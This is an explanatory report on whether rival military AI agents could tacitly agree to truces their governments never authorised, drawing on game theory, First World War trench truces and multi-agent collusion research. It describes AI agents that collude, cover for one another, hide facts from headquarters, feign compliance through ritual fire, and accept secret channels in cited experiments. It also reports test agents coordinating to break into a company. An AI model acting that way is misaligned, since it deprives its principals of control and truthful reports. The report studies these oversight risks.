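# Can AI Agents Commanding or Negotiating for Rival Forces Reach Agreements Their Human Principals Did Not Intend?

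## Background: handing military decisions to AI agents

Armed forces in several countries have begun using artificial intelligence to help make decisions, such as which threats to examine first and which targets to present to a commander. When both sides in a conflict use such systems, each system responds to the other's choices, and the two could settle into an arrangement that neither government ordered.

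Suppose two states face each other across a river, and each has put an AI agent in command of a forty-kilometre stretch of front, with instructions to hold its ground and keep losses low. In the first week, both agents order shelling every night. Then the western side runs short of ammunition and stops shelling for two nights. On the third night, the eastern side doesn't shell either. A month later, neither agent has ordered an attack for three weeks, and the agents have exchanged no messages. The eastern government is content, but the western government had counted on steady pressure there to pin down enemy brigades, which have now gone north to meet the main western offensive.

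That case is invented, and nobody has reported such an agreement between deployed military AI agents. The reasons for taking the possibility seriously come from game theory, precedents among human soldiers, experiments with pricing software, and crises simulated with AI models. Game theory is enough to explain the basic logic of the quiet front. The evidence on how close any army is to such a situation comes from official papers and press reports, which are patchy and, for China especially, hard to check.

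### Models, agents and the people they act for

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict what text comes next. It does this well enough to answer questions, summarise reports or draft an order, but on its own it only produces text. An AI agent combines a model with other components, which Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, lists as tools, memory and planning loops. The agent reads the situation, picks a step, carries it out with a tool (such as a database search or a message to a drone unit) and reads the result. It repeats this process until it reaches its goal or somebody stops it.

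Developers also train many agents by reinforcement learning. The program tries moves, a rule scores the outcomes, and the training procedure uses only those scores to make high-scoring moves more likely. Chen's *Chinese AI plays war games like a human* describes AlphaWar, a Chinese war-game program that learned partly from military strategists and partly by self-play, in which copies of one program take both sides. If an agent's score counts only ground and soldiers lost, three weeks of silence on the river will score very well, even if its government wanted the enemy pinned down.

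That government is the agent's principal, the economists' term for a person or body that someone else acts for. In military matters the principal may be a commander, a government or a head of state. The principal gives the agent a mandate, which is a written objective with permissions and limits. The trouble on the river began with the mandate, which mentioned ground and losses but not the brigades. A human colonel in the same post would probably have heard about the northern offensive or asked about it.

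An escalation ladder, a term from Cold War strategy, is an ordered list of moves from a diplomatic protest at the bottom to all-out nuclear war at the top. The American strategist Herman Kahn drew up one with 44 rungs in 1965. Planners can use such a ladder to describe any turn of a crisis as a step up, a step down or a pause, and researchers who run simulated crises often have AI models choose their moves from a similar list.

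### When advice becomes decision

An advising agent gives a person options to choose from, while an acting agent sends the order itself. Most governments say they want agents that advise, but the distinction blurs when people don't have time to check the advice. Suppose an agent offers three responses to an incoming attack, and the commander has two minutes to choose but would need twenty to check the intelligence behind any one of them. The commander can still refuse, but has no grounds for doing so, and after a few weeks of mostly good advice, approval becomes a habit. The term "delegated agent" therefore has to cover both a system with formal authority to choose moves and a system whose advice people overrule so rarely that it decides in practice.

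Armies are deliberately shortening the time they take to make decisions. Leaders quoted in the U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* gave the goal as "human decisions at machine speed". The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes an experimental platform at Fort Irwin, California, that is meant to cut planning from days or hours to seconds. Commanders could use the time saved to reflect, but they could as easily use it to act sooner, and both sides are under pressure to act sooner when the enemy has similar tools. At a Washington hearing in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

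The line between an AI system advising on a military decision and making it can be thin, as coverage of one Chinese test shows. During a simulated landing, a language-model system acting as a digital "chief of staff" detected that the location of the enemy's reserves was unknown. Two news reports differ on what it did next. La República's *China prueba una IA militar que toma decisiones en combate más rápido* (2026) says it assigned reconnaissance units to find them, while Digi24's *Inteligența artificială militară a Chinei i-a depășit pe comandanții umani* says it recommended sending such units.

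An agent that only advises can still cause unintended restraint, because it chooses which options its commander sees. If the agent on the western bank only drafts options, and none of them is an attack, the front goes quiet even though a human approves every order. Rules on autonomous weapons may require human judgment before a strike, but they don't require anyone to review a strike the agent never proposed.

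### Why two sides that would both gain from quiet may still fight

Game theorists have a standard model for the choice that each agent faces at night. To hold is to refrain from attack this turn, and to press is to attack. Give an agent 5 points for pressing while the other holds, 3 if both hold, 1 if both press, and 0 for holding alone. The western agent's points come first in each cell:

| | East holds | East presses |
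|---|---|---|
| **West holds** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **West presses** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If East holds, West gets 5 by pressing and 3 by holding. If East presses, West gets 1 by pressing and 0 by holding. West does better by pressing whatever East does, and because the table is symmetrical, the same is true for East. Both therefore press and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by holding. This is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects, each of whom gains by informing on the other. Taking turns attacking would also be worse than both holding, because each side would get 5 and 0 on alternate nights, an average of 2.5.

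The two agents meet every night, so an attack tonight can leave the attacker worse off tomorrow. The model above assumes a single turn, and it predicts that the front would never have gone quiet. A separate calculation is needed to find how much weight an agent must give to tomorrow before holding is better than attacking.

The table fits a real front only loosely. The exact numbers are arbitrary (for a single turn only their order matters), commanders have more than two moves, and smoke and bad reporting obscure each side's view of the other's moves. The numbers also stand for what each agent's score rewards, and the western government would fill in the table differently. Mutual shelling keeps the brigades on the river and mutual quiet lets them leave, so the government ranks the cell with 1, 1 above the cell with 3, 3. It faces no dilemma, because it wants pressure whatever East does. An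 arrangement that gives both agents high scores can therefore leave one of their principals worse off than steady fighting would have.

### Bargaining without talking

Even when restraint is in their interest, the two sides have to settle on the same limits, and enemies often cannot or will not discuss them. The economist Thomas Schelling addressed this problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) by studying tacit bargaining, in which parties whose interests partly conflict and partly coincide reach an understanding through their actions and through what each expects the other to expect.

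Schelling tested the idea by giving a set of puzzles to an informal sample of people. In one, two strangers had to meet in New York on a given day without having agreed on a place or an hour. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Another puzzle resembles the front in the example. Two commanders with the same map must each order troops to a line without consulting the other. Each wants as much land as possible, but neither wants a clash. Most respondents drew the line along the river, and those who drew it elsewhere almost never matched one another.

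The river has to be conspicuous, so that each side can guess that the other will settle on it, but it does not have to be fair or even make military sense. Schelling explained the limits of real wars in the same way. In the Second World War the main belligerents did not use poison gas on the battlefield in Europe, though no wartime treaty banned it, and he argued that "no gas" worked as a limit because it was simple. "Some gas" would have raised questions of how much, where and against whom, which enemies cannot settle by gesture. On the invented front, "no shelling" is a similarly simple limit, whereas the other side might not even notice a thirty per cent cut in shelling.

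Schelling's respondents were people filling in a questionnaire, and they shared a country and much common knowledge. Experiments are needed to find out whether two AI models would find the same lines conspicuous. Schelling did establish, however, that the lack of a communication channel does not rule out an understanding between two agents.

### What armed forces had delegated by December 2026

The United States has published the most on this subject. The Department of War (2026), formerly the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy on 9 January. In it, the secretary orders an "AI-first" force and tells commanders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how far an AI system does what its operators intend, so an agreement they never intended would be an alignment failure. The secretary therefore considers this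 general kind of risk less serious than delay. The secretary also wants the military to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, so the model underlying an agent on a long-running front could change several times in one campaign.

US forces used AI to help plan their air campaign against Iran, according to Сизов (2026), in *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах*. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command said one tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" in the same operation, Seck (2026) reported in *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*. Neither report describes an AI system in command. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO, 2026) counts hundreds of thousands of AI agents deployed in the first six months of GenAI.mil. But GenAI.mil is a general platform, open to civilian staff and contractors,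 so the figure is weak evidence about who directs forces.

Agent Network, one of the strategy's seven lead projects, matters more. The January text gives it a scope running "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", where the kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. The Department of War launched it on 25 June. The department's announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, says more cautiously that agents will scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and give commanders options "within seconds", but will not select or strike targets on their own. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* adds that the agents will recommend courses of action, beginning with decision-making and predictive targeting. Agent Network as described only advises, but because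 the agents work quickly and choose which options commanders see, their advice can in effect become the decision. Much of the announcement is in the future tense and testing is still to come, so the launch does not mean that Agent Network is in general use.

Outsiders disagree about how much such agents can do. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* cites Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, who argues that language models must fail on tasks above a certain complexity. It also cites an AI publisher who has seen agents do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon. The article's more useful source may be an unnamed Pentagon intelligence security official, who acknowledged that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge and said that governing all of them will be nearly impossible. A principal who cannot keep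 track of an agent would struggle to notice that it has stopped attacking.

Two further American efforts are plans. Army Cyber Command wants agents that find and disable an adversary's computer systems. Biddle (2026), in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, uncovered the programme in documents for contractors and called it nascent. Its project page requires the agents to operate "with minimal human oversight", as quoted in Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks*. Nobody outside the programme knows whether a working tool exists. The other plan is the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 30 September. Under a memo of 30 November, the Pentagon is to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and the command is to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027, according to Vincent (2026),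 in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. A new unified command also needs authority from Congress. The command's approved mission is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable unmanned systems under a human four-star headquarters.

It is harder to tell how far China's programmes have moved into use. The developers of the digital chief of staff say that it already runs on battalion command platforms, as La República reports, but the published results come from a simulation. In that simulation, it competed against five experts with an average of twelve years' service and shortened the command team's cycle of observing and deciding by 43 per cent. The developers concede that it relies on past data and performs poorly with commanders who have no recorded decisions. Chen's *Chinese scientists create and cage world’s first AI commander*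 describes a more ambitious system, a "virtual commander" at the National Defence University that holds supreme command over all branches of the forces. It is confined to computer war games in the laboratory because China forbids AI to lead its armed forces.

Purchasing records show wider ambitions. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) reviewed more than 9,000 requests that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. The military sought systems to forecast political tension, allocate resources and help set military objectives, and one that could control over 80 aircraft at once. Most requests had small budgets and deadlines of a few months, which suggests they were for prototypes, and a request to buy a system is poor evidence that anyone has fielded it. According to NBR's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, open sources do not allow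 anyone to measure how far China's forces have fielded AI, and AI-enabled command is still a long way off.

Official Chinese doctrine reserves the final decision for a human commander. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, counted 45 articles stating this rule in the military's own newspaper in 2018 and 153 in 2025. Lim treats these articles as a record of what the institution authorises in print. Purges have left only two of the seven seats on the Central Military Commission filled, and Lim, like Probasco and colleagues, sees the investment in decision aids partly as a way to compensate for officers the leadership does not trust. If that is right, the formal rule may matter less than it seems, because an inexperienced officer whose superiors trust the machine more than they trust him is unlikely to overrule it often.

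In the available record, other states mainly use advisory systems. Probasco and colleagues list Israel's Lavender and Gospel and Ukraine's Delta alongside the American Maven Smart System, all of which are decision aids.

No public report describes a state letting an AI agent negotiate with an enemy, whether over a ceasefire, a prisoner exchange or a local truce. The American and Chinese programmes above are for finding targets, planning, forecasting and attacking, and the June announcement of Agent Network does not mention dealing with an adversary. This is weak evidence that no such negotiations have happened, since governments would classify the channel and both sides would have reason to deny it. Agents could also reach an unintended agreement without being allowed to negotiate. The agents on the river needed only to decide when to fire, or to give advice that nobody overruled, and current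 programmes are moving faster toward giving agents that advisory role than toward letting them decide when to fire.

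## Deciding what counts as an agreement the principals did not intend

The quiet on the river looks the same from the western capital whatever caused it. The general staff may have ordered a pause and told few people, both agents may be saving ammunition, or each agent may be holding fire because the other does. A commander who wants the shelling to resume needs to know which explanation is true, and can draw on definitions from AI research, the records of human soldiers and statesmen, and economists' models of people who work for somebody else.

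### Published definitions, tried on a front line

AI researchers usually call unwelcome cooperation between systems collusion, and most of them are thinking of markets. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines it broadly, as "unwanted cooperation between AI systems". The paper concedes that no universal definition exists and that it may be hard to ascribe intent to simple systems. It distinguishes collusion from conflict, which it defines as any outcome that could be made better for at least one party without being made worse for another. It discusses military agents under conflict, where the worry is escalation.

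The river example belongs under both conflict and collusion, depending on whose preferences go into the table. Mutual shelling counts as conflict because it leaves both agents worse off than quiet would. If the agents stop shelling, that counts as collusion because the western government didn't want a quiet front.

Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (2023), wanted something more exact. People ordinarily expect collusion to involve a secret agreement, an intention to work together, and a gain at somebody else's expense. Foxabbott and colleagues kept only the gain at another's expense, since the harm is the same whether or not the agents hide it, and they didn't want to assume that software has intentions. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) restates their formal version, which compares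 an old set of strategies, π, with a new one, π′. Write U for what a party gets. With at least two colluders and at least one victim, the new strategies are weakly collusive if

U(π′) > U(π) for every colluder, and U(π′) < U(π) for every victim.

They are strongly collusive if both sets of strategies are also Nash equilibria, meaning that no party could do better by changing its own strategy alone.

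Let π be nightly shelling and π′ the quiet front. Moving from π to π′ raises each agent's score from 1 point to 3 and the western government loses, so the quiet front is weakly collusive. The government makes no moves in the game between the agents, so someone has to add it to the list of parties to get this result. Whether the quiet front is strongly collusive depends on how long the game lasts, because either agent would gain by attacking if the game lasted only one night.

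Suppose instead that the western government had no offensive in the north and welcomed the pause in fighting. Under the definition, the agents did not collude, because there was no victim, although they did exactly the same things and still nobody authorised them. The definition depends on harm, but a government may also care whether its agents had authority. The definition would even count as collusion a truce that two governments had ordered, if their agents gained by it and an abandoned ally lost.

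*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion* raises a different objection, that the formula needs a known value for every agent's outcomes and language models may have no coherent values to enter. Its own definition requires communication, which can be as little as observing another agent's earlier actions, and looks at actions that an outside party, such as a platform's operator, considers harmful. Two armies have no common operator. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) has a similar problem because it defines collusion as secret coordination that departs from the system designer's rules. In the river scenario there are two designers, and each would welcome the other's agent breaking its rules. A Foresight Institute working group spoke of cooperation between AI agents that harms humans, which fits price-fixing but is little help with a truce that spares soldiers and disrupts a war plan.

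Secrecy is also a poor test of whether the principals intended an agreement. The essay *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* argues that whether something is called collusion depends on who is complaining, and some readers answered that collusion means a secret agreement. But in July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI coordinated through a message board and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People called it collusion, although investigators found that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to evade human detection. A truce on a river is not secret either, since anyone within earshot knows about it.

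*Mitigating collusive self-preference by redaction and paraphrasing* comes closest, defining collusion as an agent's failure to keep to its assigned role because of its contact with other agents. This definition does not require a victim, secrecy or a shared rule-maker. However, it does not cover the western agent, which kept to the letter of its mandate but produced a result its government neither authorised nor expected. An unintended agreement is therefore a tacit or stated agreement between agents that at least one principal neither authorised nor expected, whether or not it does any harm.

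### Four kinds of quiet

| Case | On the river | Question to ask next |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered restraint | Both governments have told their agents to stop | Did each principal order the pause? If not, go down a row |
| Parallel caution | Each agent holds for reasons of its own, such as low ammunition | Does either agent hold because the other does? If so, go down a row |
| Conditional restraint | Each agent holds as long as the other does | Have the agents exchanged terms? If so, go down a row |
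| Unauthorised bargain | The agents have settled an hour or a boundary by message | Did anyone with authority approve the terms? If so, the restraint was ordered after all |

Only conditional restraint and the unauthorised bargain are agreements between the agents. A government can usually find out whether it ordered a pause by checking its own records, though it can't check the enemy's.

Telling caution from conditional restraint is much harder. An agent with standing orders to return fire will shoot back in either case, so a reprisal does little to distinguish them. The useful evidence is an attack that the mandate called for but the agent passed up because the enemy was holding back. Even matching behaviour on both banks may have an innocent cause. Hammond and colleagues point out that two AI systems' decisions can be correlated through a common cause as well as through communication.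 Two agents built on the same commercial model, for example, might avoid the same attacks without responding to each other at all.

*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion* first requires that the harmful act would not have happened without the communication. It then drops this condition in practice, because checking it means rerunning events without the message. An army cannot rerun events at a front, which is one reason to test agents for conditional restraint before deploying them.

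A tacit understanding can also be hard to distinguish from a stated one. If one side fires three shells at the same empty field every evening, that could be a habit, a threat or a message. Hammond and colleagues warn that the distinction may not hold for agents that communicate differently from humans.

The classification matters because the remedies differ. If the western agent is merely cautious, its government can restore the pressure by rewriting one mandate. If the agent's restraint is conditional on the enemy's, the same rewrite leads the enemy on the far bank to retaliate. If the agents stated a bargain, the enemy may also claim that it received a promise.

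### The trench truces of 1914 to 1918

Human soldiers reached such agreements, against orders, on the western front of the First World War. The sociologist Tony Ashworth reconstructed them in *Trench Warfare 1914–1918* (1980) from the diaries, letters and reminiscences of men in nearly all of Britain's 57 divisions, with some French and German material. The political scientist Robert Axelrod interpreted Ashworth's history as a repeated prisoner's dilemma in *Excerpts from The Evolution of Cooperation*, taken from his 1984 book. The players were battalions of about a thousand men, facing each other across 100 to 400 yards of ground.

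Some of the earliest truces seem to have begun around supper. In November 1914 British parties fetched their rations after dark, presumably while the Germans did the same, and after a couple of quiet nights the men were laughing and talking on the way back. By Christmas the two sides were fraternising openly. Over the next months soldiers sometimes arranged truces by shouting or signalling. In one section both sides set aside the hour from eight to nine in the morning for "private business", and flags marked places that snipers left alone. The high commands had not authorised these bargains and easily suppressed them with orders, courts martial and punishments for whole battalions.

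Unspoken arrangements lasted longer. Heavy rain would stop the fighting, and when the weather cleared the men sometimes didn't start again. Both sides had stopped because of the rain, but now each held back as long as the other did. In the summer of 1915 a British soldier remarked that his side could easily have shelled the crowded road behind the German trenches. It refrained because the Germans could have cut off British rations in the same way. Restraint that began at one time of day spread to other hours, and neighbouring units copied it.

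The soldiers also enforced these arrangements. German snipers fired at a spot on a cottage wall until they cut a hole in it, to show what they could do to a man. A British soldier reckoned that every rifle grenade his side fired would bring three back. Battalions rotated about every eight days, so the men leaving explained the local understandings to their replacements.

Headquarters wanted an offensive spirit, but the troops only pretended to have one. A German described the British "evening gun", which fired at the same target, at the same range, at seven o'clock every night. Some of his comrades crawled out to watch the shell burst. A British colonel learned the Germans' schedule within a day or two, and could walk towards a place under fire knowing that the shelling would stop before he got there. Ashworth called this ritualised aggression. Headquarters took it for fighting, while the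 men opposite understood it as a promise of peace. One unit kept a coil of German wire and cut off a piece whenever headquarters asked for proof that it had patrolled no-man's-land.

The truces collapsed after hundreds of raids. The British command ordered parties of ten to two hundred men into the enemy's trenches to kill or capture, partly to show its French allies that it was doing its share. Raids produced prisoners if they succeeded and casualties if they failed, and the troops could fake neither. Headquarters also controlled the size of retaliatory raids, so the men in the trenches could no longer let a quarrel die down. According to Axelrod, the commanders had not set out to destroy the truces and didn't fully realise what they were doing.

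AI agents would also have long contact with the same opponent, a local interest that differs from the general staff's, and a headquarters that counts the wrong thing. An agent with a quota of two hundred shells a night could meet it by shelling an empty field. Its logs would record the coordinates, which no general had in 1915, so ritual fire should be easier to catch if anyone compares the coordinates with the targets. Under the American strategy, an agent's model would be replaced often. This resembles the relief of a battalion, and notes left in the agent's memory could pass the arrangement on to the new model, as the briefing did for the new battalion.

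The soldiers' motives don't carry over to AI agents. Soldiers wanted to live, and some came to care about the men opposite. After a salvo interrupted one truce, a German from a Saxon unit climbed onto his parapet to apologise for "that damned Prussian artillery". For AI agents, scores or habits acquired in training would have to replace fear and fellow feeling.

### Whether the soldiers had a dilemma at all

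Axelrod assumed that on any given night a battalion did better by shooting to kill, whatever the enemy did, because a weaker enemy would be less dangerous in the next big battle. In *Methodology as ideology* (2008), the statistician Andrew Gelman rejects this assumption. He argues that holding fire immediately reduced a soldier's own risk, so explaining it doesn't require a repeated game. Marginal Revolution's *No Prisoner’s Dilemma on the Western Front* (2005) had already discussed his question of why anyone should think that shooting served the soldier. In *Joanne Gowa scooped me by 22 years* (2010), Gelman credited the political scientist Joanne Gowa with making the criticism first.

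Repetition is needed to explain the soldiers' restraint only if they would have gained by shooting on a given night. A reader of that post missed this point when objecting that the game was a repeated one because the soldiers faced each other for months. The philosophers Northcott and Alexandrova, in *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much*, call the trench study arguably the best detailed application of the dilemma to a real event, but still find its success greatly overstated.

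If holding had been the safer choice whatever the enemy did, the truces would have been caution that each side exercised independently. The three-for-one reprisals and the holes in cottage walls are hard to reconcile with that. A third possibility fits both Gelman's point and the reprisals. If the reward for attacking a quiet enemy in the river table is cut from 5 points to 2, holding earns 3 and pressing 2 against an enemy who holds. Against an enemy who presses, pressing still earns 1 and holding 0. Each side then wants to do whatever the other does, so the restraint is conditional, but neither side is tempted to break it. Gelman's criticism therefore should not reassure a government that fears unintended truces, because agents with scores like these could settle into one without giving any weight to the future.

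### Whose intention counts

Whether the humans intended an agreement depends on which humans are meant, since the battalions intended their truces and the generals did not. A workable rule is to look at the intentions of the person or body with authority to set aside the order that the agent disregarded. A battalion commander in 1915 had no authority to suspend the war in his sector. Neither would a brigade commander on the river who noticed the quiet, liked it and said nothing. The general staff would not have intended the agreement just because he approved of it, nor would the government have intended it just because the general staff said nothing.

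*Secret Wars* (2018), by the political scientist Austin Carson, describes tacit collusion between enemies at the top of the chain of command during the Korean War. From November 1950, Soviet pilots flew jet fighters from bases in Manchuria against American aircraft over northern Korea. Moscow disguised the planes with Chinese or North Korean markings and kept the pilots away from areas where the Americans might capture them. American intelligence soon knew, partly from hearing Russian on the radio, but Washington kept the matter from the public because officials feared that public demands for retaliation against the Soviet Union would widen the war. Each government could see that the other was keeping quiet, and neither had to propose secrecy.

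The leaders on both sides had authority over what they concealed, so their agreement was not unintended in the sense used here. Anyone who treats the public as the final principal in a democracy will disagree, with some reason, because Americans could not judge a war whose main facts their government had withheld. AI agents on opposing sides could hide facts from their governments in the same way that these governments hid them from their publics. One side's agent might keep its incursions deniable while the other's records them as "unidentified aircraft". Korea is not evidence that AI systems would do this, but it shows that enemies can manage what a third party learns without talking to each other.

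Those Americans may well have been safer for not knowing, so "unintended" and "harmful to the principal" need separate tests. Whether an agreement was intended depends on the principal's orders and expectations, while whether it did harm depends on a judgement about the war, which principals can get wrong. The Allied commanders of the First World War believed that equal losses would exhaust Germany first, so by their reasoning every quiet sector hurt their side. By the same reasoning the quiet helped Germany, yet the German command also wanted the truces stopped.

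### When agents on the same side cover for one another

Truces with the enemy also depended on arrangements within each army. Gunners sat well behind the trenches and had less to fear from reprisals, so they had less reason to hold fire. The infantry tried to win them over. A German artilleryman recalled that infantrymen gave the gunners any delicacies they could spare, and British infantrymen would tell a new artillery observer they hoped he wasn't going to start trouble.

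The economist Jean Tirole modelled this kind of favour in a 1986 paper, *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*. An owner hires a worker, and a supervisor to find out how hard the worker's task is. The supervisor may obtain proof, which he can hide but not forge. If the worker gains from the owner's ignorance, he can share the gain with the supervisor in return for silence. Suppose a western fire-control agent earns 2 extra points whenever headquarters wrongly believes that an attack is impossible. A second agent assesses the front and reports to headquarters. The fire-control agent can offer the assessor up to 2 points' worth of favours for silence, so headquarters must reward the assessor with at least 2 points for reporting the evidence honestly. If headquarters scores both agents on low losses in the same sector, they don't need a bribe, because silence already raises both their scores.

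Peter Feaver, in *Armed Servants* (2003), applies the same family of ideas to American generals and the civilians who direct them. Officers "work" when they do what the civilians want in the way they want it, and "shirk" when they put their own preferences first. A shirking officer may be very busy. He may inflate the estimated cost of an operation he dislikes, or carry it out slowly. In simplified form, shirking pays when

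g > p × c,

where g is the gain from having one's own way, p the chance that the civilians find out and c the cost of the punishment. The coil of wire kept p low for the trench battalions, and the raids pushed it close to 1. With AI agents the doubtful term is c. A court martial means nothing to a program, and the prospect of retraining affects its conduct only if something in its earlier training makes it respond to that prospect. Headquarters would have to rely mainly on watching the agents and on writing mandates that leave little to gain.

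Collusion between allied agents is hard to detect because they are supposed to cooperate. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, call the difficulty of telling useful cooperation from collusion the boundary problem. *Colosseum* (2026), a study of agent teams that were meant to cooperate, found that a private channel between otherwise benign agents can increase collusion. Collusive messages and collusive actions did not always occur together, so reading the messages alone would miss some cases. The study could not fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having more room to communicate.

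Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, tested whether models would accept such a channel. In a bluffing game and a resource-sharing game, they offered twelve language models a private line to one other player and described it as secret and unfair to the rest. Ten accepted at least 98 per cent of the time. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused, but when the same channel was described in neutral words, Qwen accepted 58 per cent of the offers and Claude accepted all of them. The games had no commander to deceive, so the rates are weak evidence of how often military agents would hide things from a headquarters. The effect of the wording is more worrying, because an army that linked its fire-control and assessment agents would describe the link as coordination rather than as unfair.

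## Working out when restraint pays: the crisis as a repeated game

Two agents can keep up a truce only if each would lose more on later nights by breaking it than it would gain tonight. Game theorists study this trade-off with a repeated game, a model in which the same parties face the same kind of choice turn after turn and can respond to each other's past conduct. The model gives a short formula for when restraint is the better choice. It assumes that each side pursues its score consistently, so it can show that a truce could last, but only experiments can show whether real AI models would form one. The payoffs below are invented.

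### What a broken truce costs

Suppose each agent on the river holds until the other side presses, then presses on every turn after that. An agent's payoff is T when it presses alone, R when both hold, and P when both press. In the river table, T is 5, R is 3 and P is 1. The continuation weight, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a point next turn is worth relative to a point now. If δ is 0.9, a point next turn is worth 0.9 points now, and a point the turn after that is worth 0.81.

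An agent that keeps the truce gets R every turn:

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ)

An agent that breaks it gets T once and P from then on:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ)

The truce can last if the first total is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. At 0.5, keeping the truce and breaking it are each worth 6 points. At 0.9, keeping it is worth 30 points and breaking it is worth 14.

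The threat to press permanently also has to be believable. It is in this game, because if one side presses every night, the other does best by pressing too. *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971) uses the same threat to prove more generally that players who care enough about the future can sustain any outcome they all prefer to the equilibrium of the single game.

Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) proved in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* that two sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than the minimum the other can force on it. On the river that minimum is 1 point a night, so many arrangements qualify, including unfair ones. For example, East could shell every fourth night without West shelling back, which would give West an average of 2.25 points a night and East 3.5. That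 arrangement can last if δ is at least about 0.71.

Nightly shelling is also stable at any δ, because neither agent gains by stopping alone. The threshold is therefore only the point at which a truce becomes possible. The formula doesn't predict which of the possible arrangements, if any, two agents would reach.

On a real front, δ combines how much later turns count in an agent's score with how likely the next turn is to happen. If every night counts equally and the front has a 99 per cent chance of lasting another night, δ is 0.99, far above the threshold. A turn in the model represents the time the other side needs to notice an attack and answer it. Agents that answer within minutes leave an attacker little time to profit from surprise, which favours truces. Impatience therefore probably wouldn't prevent a truce on a long static front.

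A government can set its own agent's patience. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) wrote each agent's patience into its instructions, which they call a governance decision. Pairs of sellers told to value the future kept prices higher than pairs told to ignore it. The paper also derives the same patience threshold for two sellers who set prices, and both have to meet it, so in theory one impatient agent should be enough to rule out a truce. But an agent that counts only tonight's score would also use up ammunition it needs tomorrow.

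Putting a human back in charge on one side might not end a truce either. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) models a market in which one seller stops using an AI agent and sets prices by a simple trial-and-error strategy. This sharply lowers collusive prices in large markets, but high prices can survive when there are only two sellers, which is the closer parallel to a front because a front usually has two sides.

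### How an instruction to be cautious can create an unwanted truce

The western government's mandate failed because it left out the enemy brigades. A mandate can also cause trouble by rewarding caution, as another example invented for this report illustrates.

Suppose each of two governments gets 4 points for pressing alone, 2.5 if both press, 2 if both hold, and 0 for holding alone. Both prefer mutual pressing to mutual holding, perhaps because each believes that a long fight will exhaust the other first. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, calls a game Deadlock when at least one side has this preference. If the governments chose the moves themselves, no truce could last, because either one can guarantee itself at least 2.5 points a turn by always pressing, while a truce gives it 2. The formula would require δ to be at least (4 − 2)/(4 − 2.5), or 1.33, but δ can't exceed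 1.

Now suppose both governments worry about escalation, and each takes 1 point from its agent's score for every turn on which the agent presses. The agents are then in a prisoner's dilemma, where an agent gets 3 for pressing alone, 1.5 if both press, 2 if both hold, and 0 for holding alone. The threshold is now (3 − 2)/(3 − 1.5), or 0.67. The penalty for pressing makes a truce possible, in which each agent scores 2 points a turn instead of 1.5, but each government gets 2 instead of 2.5.

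Restraint requires both sides to give their agents such an instruction. If only West penalises its agent, East's agent still scores more from mutual fighting than from quiet, so it presses, and West's agent does best by pressing back. West's planners could therefore study their own mandate closely and miss the problem, because it also depends on East's mandate, which they may not be able to see.

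The size of the penalty matters as well. The table assumes that both governments use the same one.

| Penalty per press | Press alone | Both press | Both hold | Hold alone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2.5 | 2 | 0 | Both press every turn |
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 2 | 0 | A truce can last from δ = 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 2 | 0 | A truce can last from δ = 0.33 |
| 2.25 | 1.75 | 0.25 | 2 | 0 | Each agent does best by matching the other, so a truce can last at any δ |
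| 3 | 1 | −0.5 | 2 | 0 | Each agent holds whatever the other does |

With a penalty of 3, both agents hold back out of caution, not because they have an agreement. This setting is also the most dangerous for a government whose enemy doesn't copy it. The enemy could attack every turn without retaliation and collect 4 points each time, while the cautious side would get nothing.

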